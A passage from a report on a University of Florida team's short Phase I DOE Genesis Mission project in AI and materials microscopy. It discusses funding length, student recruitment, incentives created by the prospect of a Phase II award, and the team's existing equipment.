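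The short funding period also makes it hard to recruit doctoral students, because the project may end before they finish their first year. Some of DOE's other programmes last longer. Its graduate fellowship pilot supports four years of training, and Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported $96 million in new awards for early-career researchers. But these are separate competitions, and the UF team cannot count on money from them.

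Many teams will see Phase I mainly as a way to reach the larger award. In Auburn University's *AU-led team joins AI and materials research in Genesis Mission* (2026), project leader Molaei hoped the first phase would lay the foundation for "a much larger Phase II project". Focusing on the larger award could encourage teams to choose experiments that are likely to work over those that would reveal the most. DOE could reduce this problem by giving credit for well-designed tests that expose weaknesses in the AI.

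The UF team has an advantage over most teams in such a short project because it already has a microscope, a supercomputer and software for analyzing diffraction patterns. It can spend most of the nine months connecting these to a physics-based model and testing the predictions. A team that first had to buy equipment or hire staff might have few results by its review.
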